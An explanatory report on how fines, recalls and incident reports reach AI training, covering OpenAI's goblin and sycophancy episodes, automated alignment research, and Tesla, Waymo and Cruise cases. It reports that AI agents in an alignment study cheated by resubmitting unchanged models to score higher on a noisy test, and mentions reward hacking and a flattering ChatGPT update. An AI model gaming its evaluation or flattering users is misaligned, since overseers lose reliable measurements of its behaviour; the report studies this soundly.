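# How Fines, Recalls and Incident Reports Change the Way AI Developers Train Their Models

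## How a penalty can reach a model's training

Governments enforce rules on AI products with much the same tools they use on cars, medicines and banks. A regulator that finds a violation can fine the company, block the product in its territory, or order a recall, which requires the maker to tell owners about a safety defect and fix it (for software, often by a remote update). It can also demand an incident report, a structured account of what went wrong. These tools act on the company, which may or may not respond by training differently the model whose behaviour broke the rule.

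Suppose a chatbot reveals a stranger's medical history in a country where the law forbids it. For the developer's next model to stop doing this, someone has to notice the disclosure and trace it to the model. An authority has to find that it broke the law, and the finding has to have consequences for the developer. The people who control training then have to choose a change and make it, and someone outside the company should check that it worked. The later steps depend heavily on what a developer can change in a model and how much the change costs, so that is the place to start.

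### How training sets behaviour

A language model is a very large network of numerical settings, called weights, that training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed review of the science, divides training into stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

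The developer then refines the base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further to change how it behaves, for instance by having it imitate sample answers. In reinforcement learning, people or software score the model's attempts, and training strengthens the behaviour that scored higher. Developers alternate between this training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. After release, they keep updating the model, mostly by more fine-tuning, so they don't have to repeat pretraining.

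Scores can reinforce habits that nobody meant to reward. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models used goblins and gremlins in metaphors more and more often. OpenAI found that a "Nerdy" personality option accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblins. The reward signal for that personality had favoured answers with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets that the company audited. The habit also grew, at nearly the same relative rate, in answers produced without the Nerdy instructions. Developers often reuse a model's outputs in later fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many goblins in that data too. A habit that regulators do care about, such as disclosing medical histories, could enter a model and spread through it in the same way.

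### The layers of change

A developer can try to fix a failure in an AI product at several depths, by changing the access rules, the filters, the system prompt, later training, or the model as a whole. The *layer of change* is the part of the product that the fix alters.

Developers can restrict who uses a model and for what, or filter its inputs and outputs, without changing its weights. In June 2026 Anthropic released a single underlying model as two products: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable's safeguards redirect certain requests about hacking, biology or chemistry to an older model that lacks the ability to fulfil them. A developer can tighten a filter like this without waiting for a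 training run. Anthropic tuned the safeguards conservatively and concedes that they sometimes catch customers' harmless requests, though they trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. Because the underlying model has not changed, the failure returns as soon as someone removes the filter or finds a way past it.

Changing the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, takes even less work. When an update made ChatGPT flatter its users in April 2025, an OpenAI employee wrote that a first fix had gone out "last night"; the software developer Willison (2025) recorded the remark and compared the prompts before and after. Prompt fixes are also the easiest to undo. OpenAI added a line of instructions to suppress mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool, and then published a command that removes the line, which suggests that the habit is still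 in the model's weights.

A company can also restore an older version of a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) dates the update that made its model flatter users to 25 April and the start of its withdrawal to 28 April. Restoring an older version is quick, but it requires a version without the fault and loses any other improvements the update made.

Later training takes more labour and computing, but it alters the weights, so the fix stays with the model wherever it runs. Further training can weaken that fix, however. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, trained small open models to refuse harmful requests and then trained them further on ordinary material. One model with seven billion weights gave harmful answers to 49% of test requests after the safety training and to 75% after the ordinary training. The researchers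 suggest that models learn refusal as a stock phrase. Half of one popular model's replies to harmful requests began "I cannot provide information", and such a narrow habit is easy to learn and overwrite. When they instead trained the seven-billion-weight model on answers that explained what was wrong with each request, the two figures fell to 29% and 59%, but the ordinary training still raised the rate of harmful answers by 30 percentage points. Commercial models often go through further rounds of training. Willison (2025) counted five major updates to the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT in roughly its first year.

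The deepest change is to the whole model, starting with its pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed documents on dangerous biology from the training data and trained models from scratch on the rest. These models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore that knowledge, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had rarely survived more than a few dozen. The filtering took less than 1% of the total computing, but a developer that has already trained its model must retrain it from scratch or wait for the next generation to use this method. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information that a user or a search tool supplied.

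Removing documents from the training data works better for dangerous knowledge than for bad conduct, because no specific set of documents teaches a model to flatter. Pretraining still affects conduct. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that models given extra text about well-behaved AI during pretraining showed misaligned behaviour 9% of the time after post-training, compared with 34% for models that had the same post-training but not the extra text.

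So the fast fixes are the shallow ones, and deeper fixes can come too late for a model already in training. OpenAI removed the reward that caused the problem and filtered the creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause, and its answers mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4's. If a legal decision arrives when the next model is already in training, the developer may be able to do little for that model beyond adding a prompt, a filter or a late round of fine-tuning.

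### What it takes to train out a known failure

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) give the best recent figures on the cost of the middle option, later training, once a developer knows exactly what is wrong. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, they had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten failures, including deception, privacy violations, social bias, sycophancy (caving to a user's stated belief) and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

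Five agents worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature, propose a method, train a small open model for about half an hour on one chip, and submit the result to a separate evaluator. The evaluator scored it on three to five public benchmarks and took the geometric mean of the improvements, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. It also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model.

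On all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the starting score and a perfect one, compared with 20% for the human researchers in the study. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the 28 humans each had up to eight hours to write down an idea and couldn't revise it after seeing results.

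Each agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours cost less than $1,000, excluding the price of the chips. In an early test on a commercial model, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent spent about 60 hours working on an unfinished version of Opus 4.8. With about 2,400 training examples, the unfinished model reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

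Fixing a failure that somebody has already defined and measured may therefore cost very little by a large developer's standards. Most of the difficulty is in defining and measuring it. If a regulator finds that a company took "inadequate precautions", the agents have nothing to optimise until someone turns that finding into a test. The developer can then keep the test and run it on every later version to see whether the failure has returned. It would need to keep checking because Chen and colleagues did not test whether their gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and the fading that Zhang and colleagues measured is a reason to doubt that they do.

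Researchers also disagree about how far the approach extends. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* that automating this research could lead people to believe that a dangerously misaligned system is safe, even if no agent is trying to sabotage the work. They worry about questions where human judges cannot easily spot a mistake. Chen and colleagues chose failures with public benchmarks partly to avoid that problem, so the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Even with benchmarks, 39 of the 1,601 methods involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of scoring higher by chance. Case studies from the research group Arcadia Impact, *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, describe similar cheating and add that the metric often fails to measure what the task is meant to achieve. A company that trains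 against a regulator's test could face both problems.

### The chain from violation to training

Seven steps lead from a broken rule to a better model: detection, attribution, a legal finding, a cost to the firm, a decision by those who control training, a change to the training, and an outside check.

Sometimes nobody who could act on a failure sees it. Most chatbot conversations are private, and the developer holds the logs. Even the developer can miss a gradual change in a model's behavior. No test score dropped when OpenAI's model began using the word "goblin" more often. The company noticed because users complained about the model's tone and a safety researcher asked colleagues to include the word in a check.

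To attribute a harm to a model's training, an outsider must first show that it came from the model rather than from another firm's instructions, a broken filter or a user who worked hard to provoke it. Someone must then find out which part of training produced the behaviour. In the goblin case, that meant comparing outputs from inside the reinforcement learning runs, which regulators would not ordinarily have.

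A legal finding needs a rule that covers the behaviour, an authority with jurisdiction over the company, and proof that holds up on appeal. A settlement can end a case before anyone establishes what the model did or why.

The firm that trains the model must then bear the cost, but in much of the AI industry another firm may bear it instead. A travel agency that builds a booking assistant on another company's model, for example, may pay the fine and take the blame when the assistant gives bad legal advice. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models this arrangement mathematically. One provider decides how much safety training to do, several competing firms negotiate fees for using the model, and these firms may then add safety training of their own. Accidents cost the provider nothing directly, but it still has a reason to invest in safety because it can charge more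 for a safer model. Since bargaining leaves the provider with only part of the benefit, it may invest too little.

In Tsoy's theoretical model, the provider's investment in safety does not depend on how much accidents cost, as long as the downstream firms do some safety training themselves. A larger fine therefore leads those firms to do more safety training but does not change how the provider trains the base model. The analysis assumes a single provider and perfect enforcement and excludes catastrophic accidents, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of its effect.

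A company's legal department may handle the fine while the training team is judged on capability, speed and release dates. If no one with authority over data, rewards or release is held accountable for the fine, it remains a legal expense. Even if such a person orders a change, it can be a surface fix, such as an output filter, that leaves training as it was, or it can come too late to affect the model already in use.

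An outside check fails when the checker has no access, tests only once, or lets the company try as often as it likes. The agents that resubmitted unchanged models had understood that retaking a noisy test raises the chance of passing. A model that passes one time in five has about an 89% chance of passing at least once in ten tries.

A chain of seven steps is likely to fail somewhere, even when each step is fairly reliable. If each step succeeded 80% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would succeed about 20% of the time. In practice the steps are not independent, and companies sometimes skip several of them. OpenAI, for example, withdrew its flattering update within days, well before any authority could have reached a finding. Fear of a penalty can have the same effect as the penalty itself.

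### When a fix pays for itself

The economist Gary Becker gave the standard answer in 1968, in an essay reprinted as Becker (1974), *Crime and Punishment*. A person commits an offence, on this account, if the expected benefit exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. With *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment in money, *Y* for the gain from the offence and *U* for the value that the offender places on money, the expected value of offending is

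*p* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) × *U*(*Y*).

Raising either the probability of a fine, *p*, or its size, *f*, makes the offence less attractive. For a company that treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 million as equivalent to a sure loss of $10 million, a fix that costs *c* is worthwhile if it lowers the expected penalty by more than *c*. When the size of the fine is fixed, the expected penalty falls by the drop in *p* multiplied by *f*.

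A hypothetical developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion could be fined at most $1.5 billion under a law that caps fines at 3% of turnover, as the EU's AI Act does for the largest providers of general-purpose models. A $200 million fix that removes the risk entirely pays for itself only if the chance of the full fine without it exceeds 200/1,500, or about 13%. If the fix only halves the risk, that chance must exceed about 27%. If the likely fine is $15 million, the fix would cost more than the fine even if the fine were certain.

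Delay weakens the penalty further. Suppose the fine arrives after four years of investigation and appeals, and the company discounts future money at 10% a year. The $1.5 billion is then worth about $1.02 billion today, and the threshold rises from 13% to nearly 20%. The fix may also delay a release. If the release would have raised sales by 5%, holding it back for a month loses the company about $208 million in revenue. If most of that is profit, the fix costs around $400 million in total, and the threshold is about 27% even before discounting the fine. This is one reason the low cost of Chen and colleagues' training runs does not establish that a fix is cheap, since delaying a release can cost more than the training.

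Lost sales can also help the regulator by adding to the penalty. A three-month block in a market that supplies a tenth of turnover removes $1.25 billion in sales. At a profit margin of 40%, the company immediately loses $500 million in profit. With the $15 million fine, the combined penalty is $515 million, so the $200 million fix is worth making once the chance of that penalty passes about 39%. Damage to reputation adds to the penalty in the same way, although nobody can put a figure on it in advance and, as in Tsoy's model, it may fall on the firm whose name is on the product.

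Regulators can raise either the probability of a penalty or its size. Becker shows that the two are interchangeable only for offenders who are indifferent to risk. Risk-averse offenders respond more to a larger fine, and risk-seeking offenders respond more to a higher chance of being caught. If offenders are indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy for the state is to catch very few of them and impose very large fines on those few, since investigations cost money and fines bring it in. A cap on fines rules out this policy. Once fines reach the cap, regulators can increase the expected penalty only by finding and proving more violations.

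Fixes can also be more or less thorough, which the example left out. In Tsoy's model, higher fines raise total investment in safety, but with diminishing returns. For example, under one plausible setting, doubling the part of accident costs that further training can remove raises the amount of safety data that downstream firms aim for by about 41%.

### Why a fine gives no direction

The condition determines whether some fix is worth paying for, but not which one. An ordinary fine is a flawed way to influence that choice, and a larger fine does not reliably correct the flaw.

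If the invented developer has a 20% chance of the $1.5 billion fine, retraining for $200 million would bring that chance to zero and save $300 million in expected fines. The company would be $100 million better off, so retraining passes the simple test. But the company could also patch the problem for $1 million by changing the system prompt and adding a filter. The patch would stop the most obvious version of the failure, which an investigator would probably try first, and cut the chance of a fine to 12%. That would save $120 million in expected fines, a net gain of $119 million, so the company chooses the patch. Retraining after that would save another $180 million in expected fines, which is less than it costs.

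The company is responding to the chance of a penalty, which it can lower without fixing the failure. It can keep fewer logs, word its reports narrowly or make its product harder for outsiders to test. Where concealing a failure costs less than fixing it, a larger fine can lead the company to conceal more.

If the regulator returns after six months with reworded requests to check whether the failure has come back, the patch lowers the chance of a fine only to 17%. It now saves $45 million, for a net gain of $44 million, while retraining still yields $100 million. The fine is still $1.5 billion, but the company retrains because its chance of being fined now depends on how well the fix works.

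## Recalls of driving software: Tesla and Waymo

American vehicle law already allows the kind of follow-up check that would make a company prefer a working fix to a superficial one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator for vehicle safety, can investigate a completed recall if it suspects that the remedy has failed. It has done this with Tesla, whose driver-assistance software requires human supervision, and with Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis.

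### How a recall works

A company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or equipment must report it to NHTSA within five working days. NHTSA's *Recalls* page gives two grounds for a recall: an unreasonable safety risk or a failure to meet minimum safety standards. Tesla's and Waymo's software recalls are based on the first, and people can disagree about how much risk is unreasonable.

The company files a "Part 573" report, named after the regulation that requires it, describing the defect, the events that led to the recall, the number of vehicles and the remedy. It may file before it has a final fix, as Waymo did in May 2026. NHTSA's reply to Waymo, *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), lists duties that follow a filing, such as describing the remedy and amending the report. The repair must be free to owners, and the company then sends quarterly completion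 reports, which count the vehicles it has repaired.

If a company does not report a defect, NHTSA can investigate, and members of the public can petition it to do so. The agency usually begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it demands documents and data, and may go on to an engineering analysis with its own tests. If it finds a defect, it asks for a recall. If the company refuses, the agency can hold a public meeting, issue a formal decision and order one, but cases rarely get that far. The law requires a recall once a company has determined that a safety defect exists, even though companies like to call their recalls "voluntary".

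The follow-up inquiry is called a recall query. Completion reports cannot replace it because they only count installations, and a fault can persist even after every car in a fleet has the new software.

Fines play a small part in these recalls. The federal government can fine a company for failing to report or remedy a defect, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations at 2025 rates, but not for the defect itself. A developer that reports on time and sends out an update therefore owes no federal fine, however carelessly it trained the software.

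### Crash reports under the Standing General Order

In June 2021 NHTSA issued a Standing General Order that requires companies to report certain crashes, so that it can learn of failures to investigate. The order covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving, and driver assistance systems, which steer and brake under a human's supervision. A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. Companies originally had one day to report the most serious crashes, and they reported less serious crashes of cars with automated driving systems monthly.

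An amendment in June 2025 reduced these reporting duties. Companies now have five days to report a serious crash. They no longer have to report a driver-assistance crash if the only qualifying result was that a car was towed, and they must report a minor crash of a driverless car only if it causes more than $1,000 of property damage. The change removes some paperwork of little value, but it also leaves investigators with fewer records of small collisions that might help them spot a pattern early.

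The public sees less than NHTSA does, because companies can ask the agency to keep parts of a report confidential. *Tesla Autopilot was on in I-35 crash that killed its driver* (Lambert, 2026) describes a crash in Missouri in which a Tesla Model Y left the interstate. Tesla confirmed in its filing that driver assistance was on, but the public version is partly redacted. The agency also relies on companies to report crashes completely, and it fined the robotaxi firm Cruise for leaving a crucial part out of a report.

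The order covers only crashes, which is its largest gap for anyone interested in how software behaves. If a driverless car passes a stopped school bus without hitting anyone, the order does not require the company to report it, even though the car has broken the law and exposed a fault in its software.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Autosteer, the steering feature of Tesla's Autopilot, keeps a car in its lane while the driver watches the road. NHTSA began investigating it in August 2021, after a series of Teslas using it ran into stationary emergency vehicles. The agency reviewed 956 crashes and found 211 in which the front of the Tesla struck a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid. It also found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers had apparently misused the system in foreseeable ways.

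In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. Tesla disagreed with the agency's analysis but agreed to the recall. In its report, it described the defect as Autosteer controls that might not be enough to keep drivers from misusing the feature. Defined this way, the defect was in how the car supervised its driver, so Tesla could fix it without improving the car's driving.

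The remote update made the visual alerts more prominent and simplified how drivers switch Autosteer on and off. It added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from highways or approached traffic lights, and it suspended the feature for those who repeatedly failed to pay attention. In language-model terms, Tesla changed the warnings and the access rules. It listed no change to the networks that recognise the road and steer.

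NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and opened a recall query at the same time. It cited crashes in cars that already had the update and the results of its own early tests. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and drivers could easily reverse it. In May the agency told Tesla that it had identified 20 crashes since the update and had been unable to find a difference between the warnings drivers received before and after the recall.

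The test result is stronger evidence than the crash count because it compares the warnings directly and does not depend on mileage. Twenty crashes among two million cars over a few months do not show whether the crash rate rose or fell, since nobody outside Tesla knew how far people had driven with Autosteer on in either period. The query was still open at the end of 2025, about twenty months after it began and two years after Tesla sent out the remedy.

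Tesla has also recalled software because of how it drives. In February 2022 it switched off a rule that let cars using Full Self-Driving, its more ambitious product, roll slowly through stop signs. A year later it recalled about 363,000 cars because the same product could enter junctions unsafely, for example by going straight on from a turn-only lane. In early 2024 Tesla replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a neural network trained on video. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation covering about 2.9 million cars after 58 reports of traffic violations, including running red lights.

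No public evidence ties those violations to the rewrite. But when a network replaces code, the rules written into that code are lost, and the network follows them only if it learned them in training. The developer needs regression tests based on the old recalls to check whether it did.

Tesla now runs its own robotaxis, as Waymo does. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) records a petition, opened on 9 October 2026, alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed posted speed limits in active school zones. The agency estimates that the fleet has 1,000 cars. The petitioner submitted three links to video footage as evidence, and NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition.

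### Waymo's first recalls

Waymo owns all its cars, so it can update them without waiting for customers to accept the update. Its software combines trained networks, written instructions and detailed maps, and a remote update can change any of them. The Part 573 form has a field for how the remedy differs from the recalled component, where a company could choose to mention retraining.

The first recall came after two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other in Phoenix in December 2023. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, and the software wrongly predicted where the pickup would go. Driving software typically uses a trained network to predict how other vehicles will move, so retraining would have been a natural repair. But in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo states only that it fixed the problem in a new software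 release.

Waymo gave more detail in June 2024, after a car pulling over in an alley hit a wooden utility pole. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists the conditions for such a crash, including that the perception system assigned the pole a low "damage score" and that the map had no hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. Waymo updated the software and the map in all 672 vehicles within 16 days of the crash. The new map entries are explicit data that someone could inspect, but Waymo does not say how it changed the car's response to poles.

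In the third case NHTSA acted first, opening an investigation in May 2024 that cited seven collisions with gates and chains. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), Waymo had already spotted the problem and was working on updates. Waymo told the agency about nine more collisions and finished updating its cars on 26 December 2024, more than seven months after the investigation began. It filed the recall the following May, "to fulfill relevant regulatory reporting obligations". In the section of the form on how the remedy differs, Waymo wrote only that it "includes a new software update". The investigation may have sped up the work, but nobody outside the company can tell.

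### The school bus recall

Texas drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, and stay stopped. From autumn 2025, Waymo's cars sometimes stopped and then drove on too early. The company traced the fault to two parts of its software that worked badly together.

An older feature kept Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that after this change the software sometimes concluded that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The older feature then made the car move off to clear the path, even though moving was dangerous.

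Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. A video from Atlanta also showed a Waymo going around a stopped school bus, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Because Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA inferred that similar incidents had likely happened before. In Austin, cameras on the buses' stop arms recorded violations, so the school district could check the software independently of Waymo.

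Waymo's engineers identified the cause in October. The company does not give the exact date, so it is unclear whether this was before the federal investigation began. On 30 October an internal safety committee approved releasing a fix outside the normal schedule, and every car had it by 17 November.

Austin's school district sent Waymo a letter listing 19 school bus violations. The Robot Report notes that five of them came after Waymo had assured the district that updates would solve the problem. The district asked the company to stop driving while children were boarding and leaving buses. Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, then asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a fix, and whether it would file a recall. Waymo agreed to the recall. It declined to suspend service because it believed the recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees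 to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

After the remedy, the software no longer put getting out of a school bus's way ahead of staying stopped while the bus's lights flashed. Engineers could make this change by writing a rule, adjusting the weight the software gives each goal, or retraining a network, and Waymo doesn't disclose which it did. It also mentions "other enhancements" around school buses without describing them.

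### Violations after the fix

On 12 January 2026, about two months after the update, a Waymo in Austin stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up children. Its software sent a question to a remote assistant in Michigan, one of the people who help the cars in unclear situations, asking whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate. The NTSB found that five human drivers had passed the same bus.

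The November fix could not have prevented this violation, because a person made the error. Waymo had defined the defect as one way of passing a school bus, and it counted 12 citations that matched. The district's longer list may include violations that never led to a citation, but it may also include violations with causes the recall did not cover. A recall repairs only the defect the company has defined, and the law the cars were breaking covers more than that defect.

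School Transportation News reported that the district's count had reached 24 by mid-January. In March, the district's police department told The Texas Tribune (2026) that it had issued 25 tickets since August. Assistant chief Travis Pickford said that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, but "the Waymos were not learning." But in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*, Waymo said that its performance had materially improved since the update.

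In November 2026 NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after Waymo finished the update. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the agency has not published the total number of incidents. Waymo says it has had no school bus citations since March.

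These claims can all be true. Austin's published figures do not seem to show a majority of incidents after the update, so NHTSA has probably counted incidents elsewhere or ones that drew no ticket. The period after the update was also much longer, and Waymo's fleet grew in the meantime. If NHTSA's count runs into the autumn of 2026, most incidents could fall after the update even if the weekly rate had halved. The update did not stop the violations, but how far it reduced them depends on numbers that NHTSA and Waymo have not published.

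In December 2025 Waymo collected data on the Austin school district's buses, including their light patterns, apparently to help its cars recognise the signals. This is more closely related to training than anything in the recall report, because developers normally use such data to train or test perception networks. If Waymo trained on the data, then pressure from a school district influenced what its models learned from, but the company has not published how it used the data or whether it helped.

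### Floods, roadworks and the freeway ban

In April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected flood water on a 40 mph road, slowed down, but still drove into it. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company used weather controls and maps that same day to restrict where and when its cars could drive if floods were likely. These restrictions are equivalent to an access rule on a chatbot. They make a car less likely to encounter a flooded road, but the software still responds badly to one. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report.

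Waymo's cars have had more trouble with construction zones on freeways. In April, six cars drove past ramp closure signs into planned roadworks in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving, added mitigations, and then lifted the restrictions. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided in June to issue a recall.

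NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says the software may have either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, an error much like the one with the school buses. The update improved recognition, corrected the priorities and made the cars slow down when they might be in a construction zone. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ability to help. Better recognition usually comes from further training, so this is the most likely case of a recall changing a trained model, although Waymo never says it retrained one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

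The failure recurred within months. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's later recall documents list eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November 2026, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt. On 10 November, a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock. California's Department of Motor Vehicles called the repeated incursions "an imminent hazard to public safety" and barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide.

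On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering what appears to be its entire fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo was still working on the remedy. The other followed a collision in which a car had obeyed a police officer's directions before something briefly obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished that update on 6 November, so the recall again covered software it had already replaced. The public description of the update, that the cars now respond better to manual commands, does not show whether Waymo changed a rule or a model.

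### Whether remote recalls deter

Critics of software recalls argue that they cost too little to deter anyone. Waymo's account of its first recall, *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024), supports them. The company explained that the notice served to inform the public of an update already under way, and that its taxi service had continued without interruption. Waymo had no owners to notify or dealers to pay, and it had already paid for the engineering when it filed, so the recall itself added little beyond paperwork and a day of bad press.

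The tickets in Austin were also a small penalty. Texas law sets a maximum fine of $1,250 for a first offence of passing a stopped school bus. Even at that rate, 25 tickets would come to $31,250, and the district says that Waymo paid each of its tickets on time. The company readily accepted a recall but refused to keep its cars off the road for a few hours on school days, evidently because it considered the lost service worse than the recall and the fines.

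One argument for remote updates is that recalls exist to repair vehicles, and remote updates do this very well. Many owners never take a recalled car to a dealer, so defects that need a dealer's repair stay on the road for years. Waymo installed its school bus fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles in 12 days. Easy recalls also encourage companies to report defects early. If recalls were more burdensome, companies might delay admitting defects, and the whole fleet would keep driving with the fault in the meantime.

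That is a good argument for keeping the recall itself cheap, but a weaker defence of the whole system, because an update installed within 12 days may not fix the fault. Tesla's warnings, Waymo's school bus fix and its construction zone update all reached cars quickly, but reports of similar failures followed each of them. Remote updates can also spread faults just as fast. The August 2025 release put the school bus problem into most of Waymo's fleet within about a month.

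A recall query provides the missing check on whether a remedy works, but it is slow. NHTSA opened Tesla's query four months after the recall and Waymo's eleven months after, and a company can usually keep operating as before while a query is open. California acted within days of the November incidents because it controls permission to drive there. Texas had barred its cities from regulating driverless cars in 2017, so Austin's school district could only issue tickets and send letters. The cost of the freeway ban to Waymo also grows each week until it has a working remedy, while a ticket costs the same whether or not the car stops for the next bus.

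## Cruise: the penalty for an incomplete incident report

California suspended the driverless permit of Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi subsidiary, three years before the state barred Waymo from its freeways. One of Cruise's cars had dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street, and the company had left the dragging out of its account to regulators. Three authorities later fined Cruise for the omission.

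### The crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. A human-driven Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her into the next lane, in front of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car had barely begun to brake when it ran her over. It stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then moved again and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph.

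The engineering firm Exponent investigated the crash for Cruise and traced the second movement to the software's mistake about where the car had hit the woman. Its analysis is an appendix to a law firm's report that Cruise (2024) filed with the state. The software was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact with a person, but to let the car pull over first after a side impact. Just before the crash, the laser sensors that the collision system relied on detected only the woman's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car and made it pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but the software failed to recognize this because of an error in its map. The car stopped because one rear wheel was turning out of step with the others, which the software treated as a fault.

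Exponent thought that a careful human driver would probably have hit the woman too, but would not have driven on without checking what had happened.

### What Cruise told each regulator

At 3:45 the next morning, a Cruise engineer posted in the company's incident channel that the car had moved after the impact, apparently with the woman underneath. More than 100 employees knew this before Cruise began briefing officials that day. The company planned to show officials a 45-second video of the crash and answer any questions they asked.

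Cruise's call with NHTSA took place early in the day. In the preparatory meeting, Cruise's deputy general counsel had called the car's second movement, when it dragged the pedestrian, the "biggest issue candidly", but nobody raised it on the call. The crash video kept freezing, and at least two people recalled that the presenter paused it at the impact and never restarted it. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video at 1:40 that afternoon. Less than an hour later, it filed the written crash report required by the Standing General Order but left out the dragging.

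The director of California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) was at Cruise's offices that day for a previously scheduled meeting about expanding the company's fleet. DMV officials say the video they saw ended at the car's first stop. Most of the Cruise employees present recall the full video being played, and a forensic check of the presenter's computer could not determine which account was correct. Cruise did not give the DMV a copy of the video until 13 October, and the department first learned of the dragging from another agency.

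Cruise phoned the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services. According to a sworn statement filed by the CPUC (2023), the caller told a CPUC analyst that the car had stopped immediately and contacted remote assistance. The caller says he offered to show the video, but the analyst denies this. Cruise's written account, sent to the commission on 19 October with the full video, said that the car had pulled over but did not mention that a woman was under it.

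Only San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials saw the video without interruption. They noticed the second movement and had Cruise replay the clip up to half a dozen times. When they asked whether the car was moving with the woman underneath, Cruise said yes.

### How the omission happened

Cruise and General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to find out what had gone wrong. The firm reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. It found that executives were preoccupied with news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole accident and left out the Nissan. Cruise's press team kept telling reporters that the car had come to a complete stop after the impact, even after the team's senior members knew otherwise.

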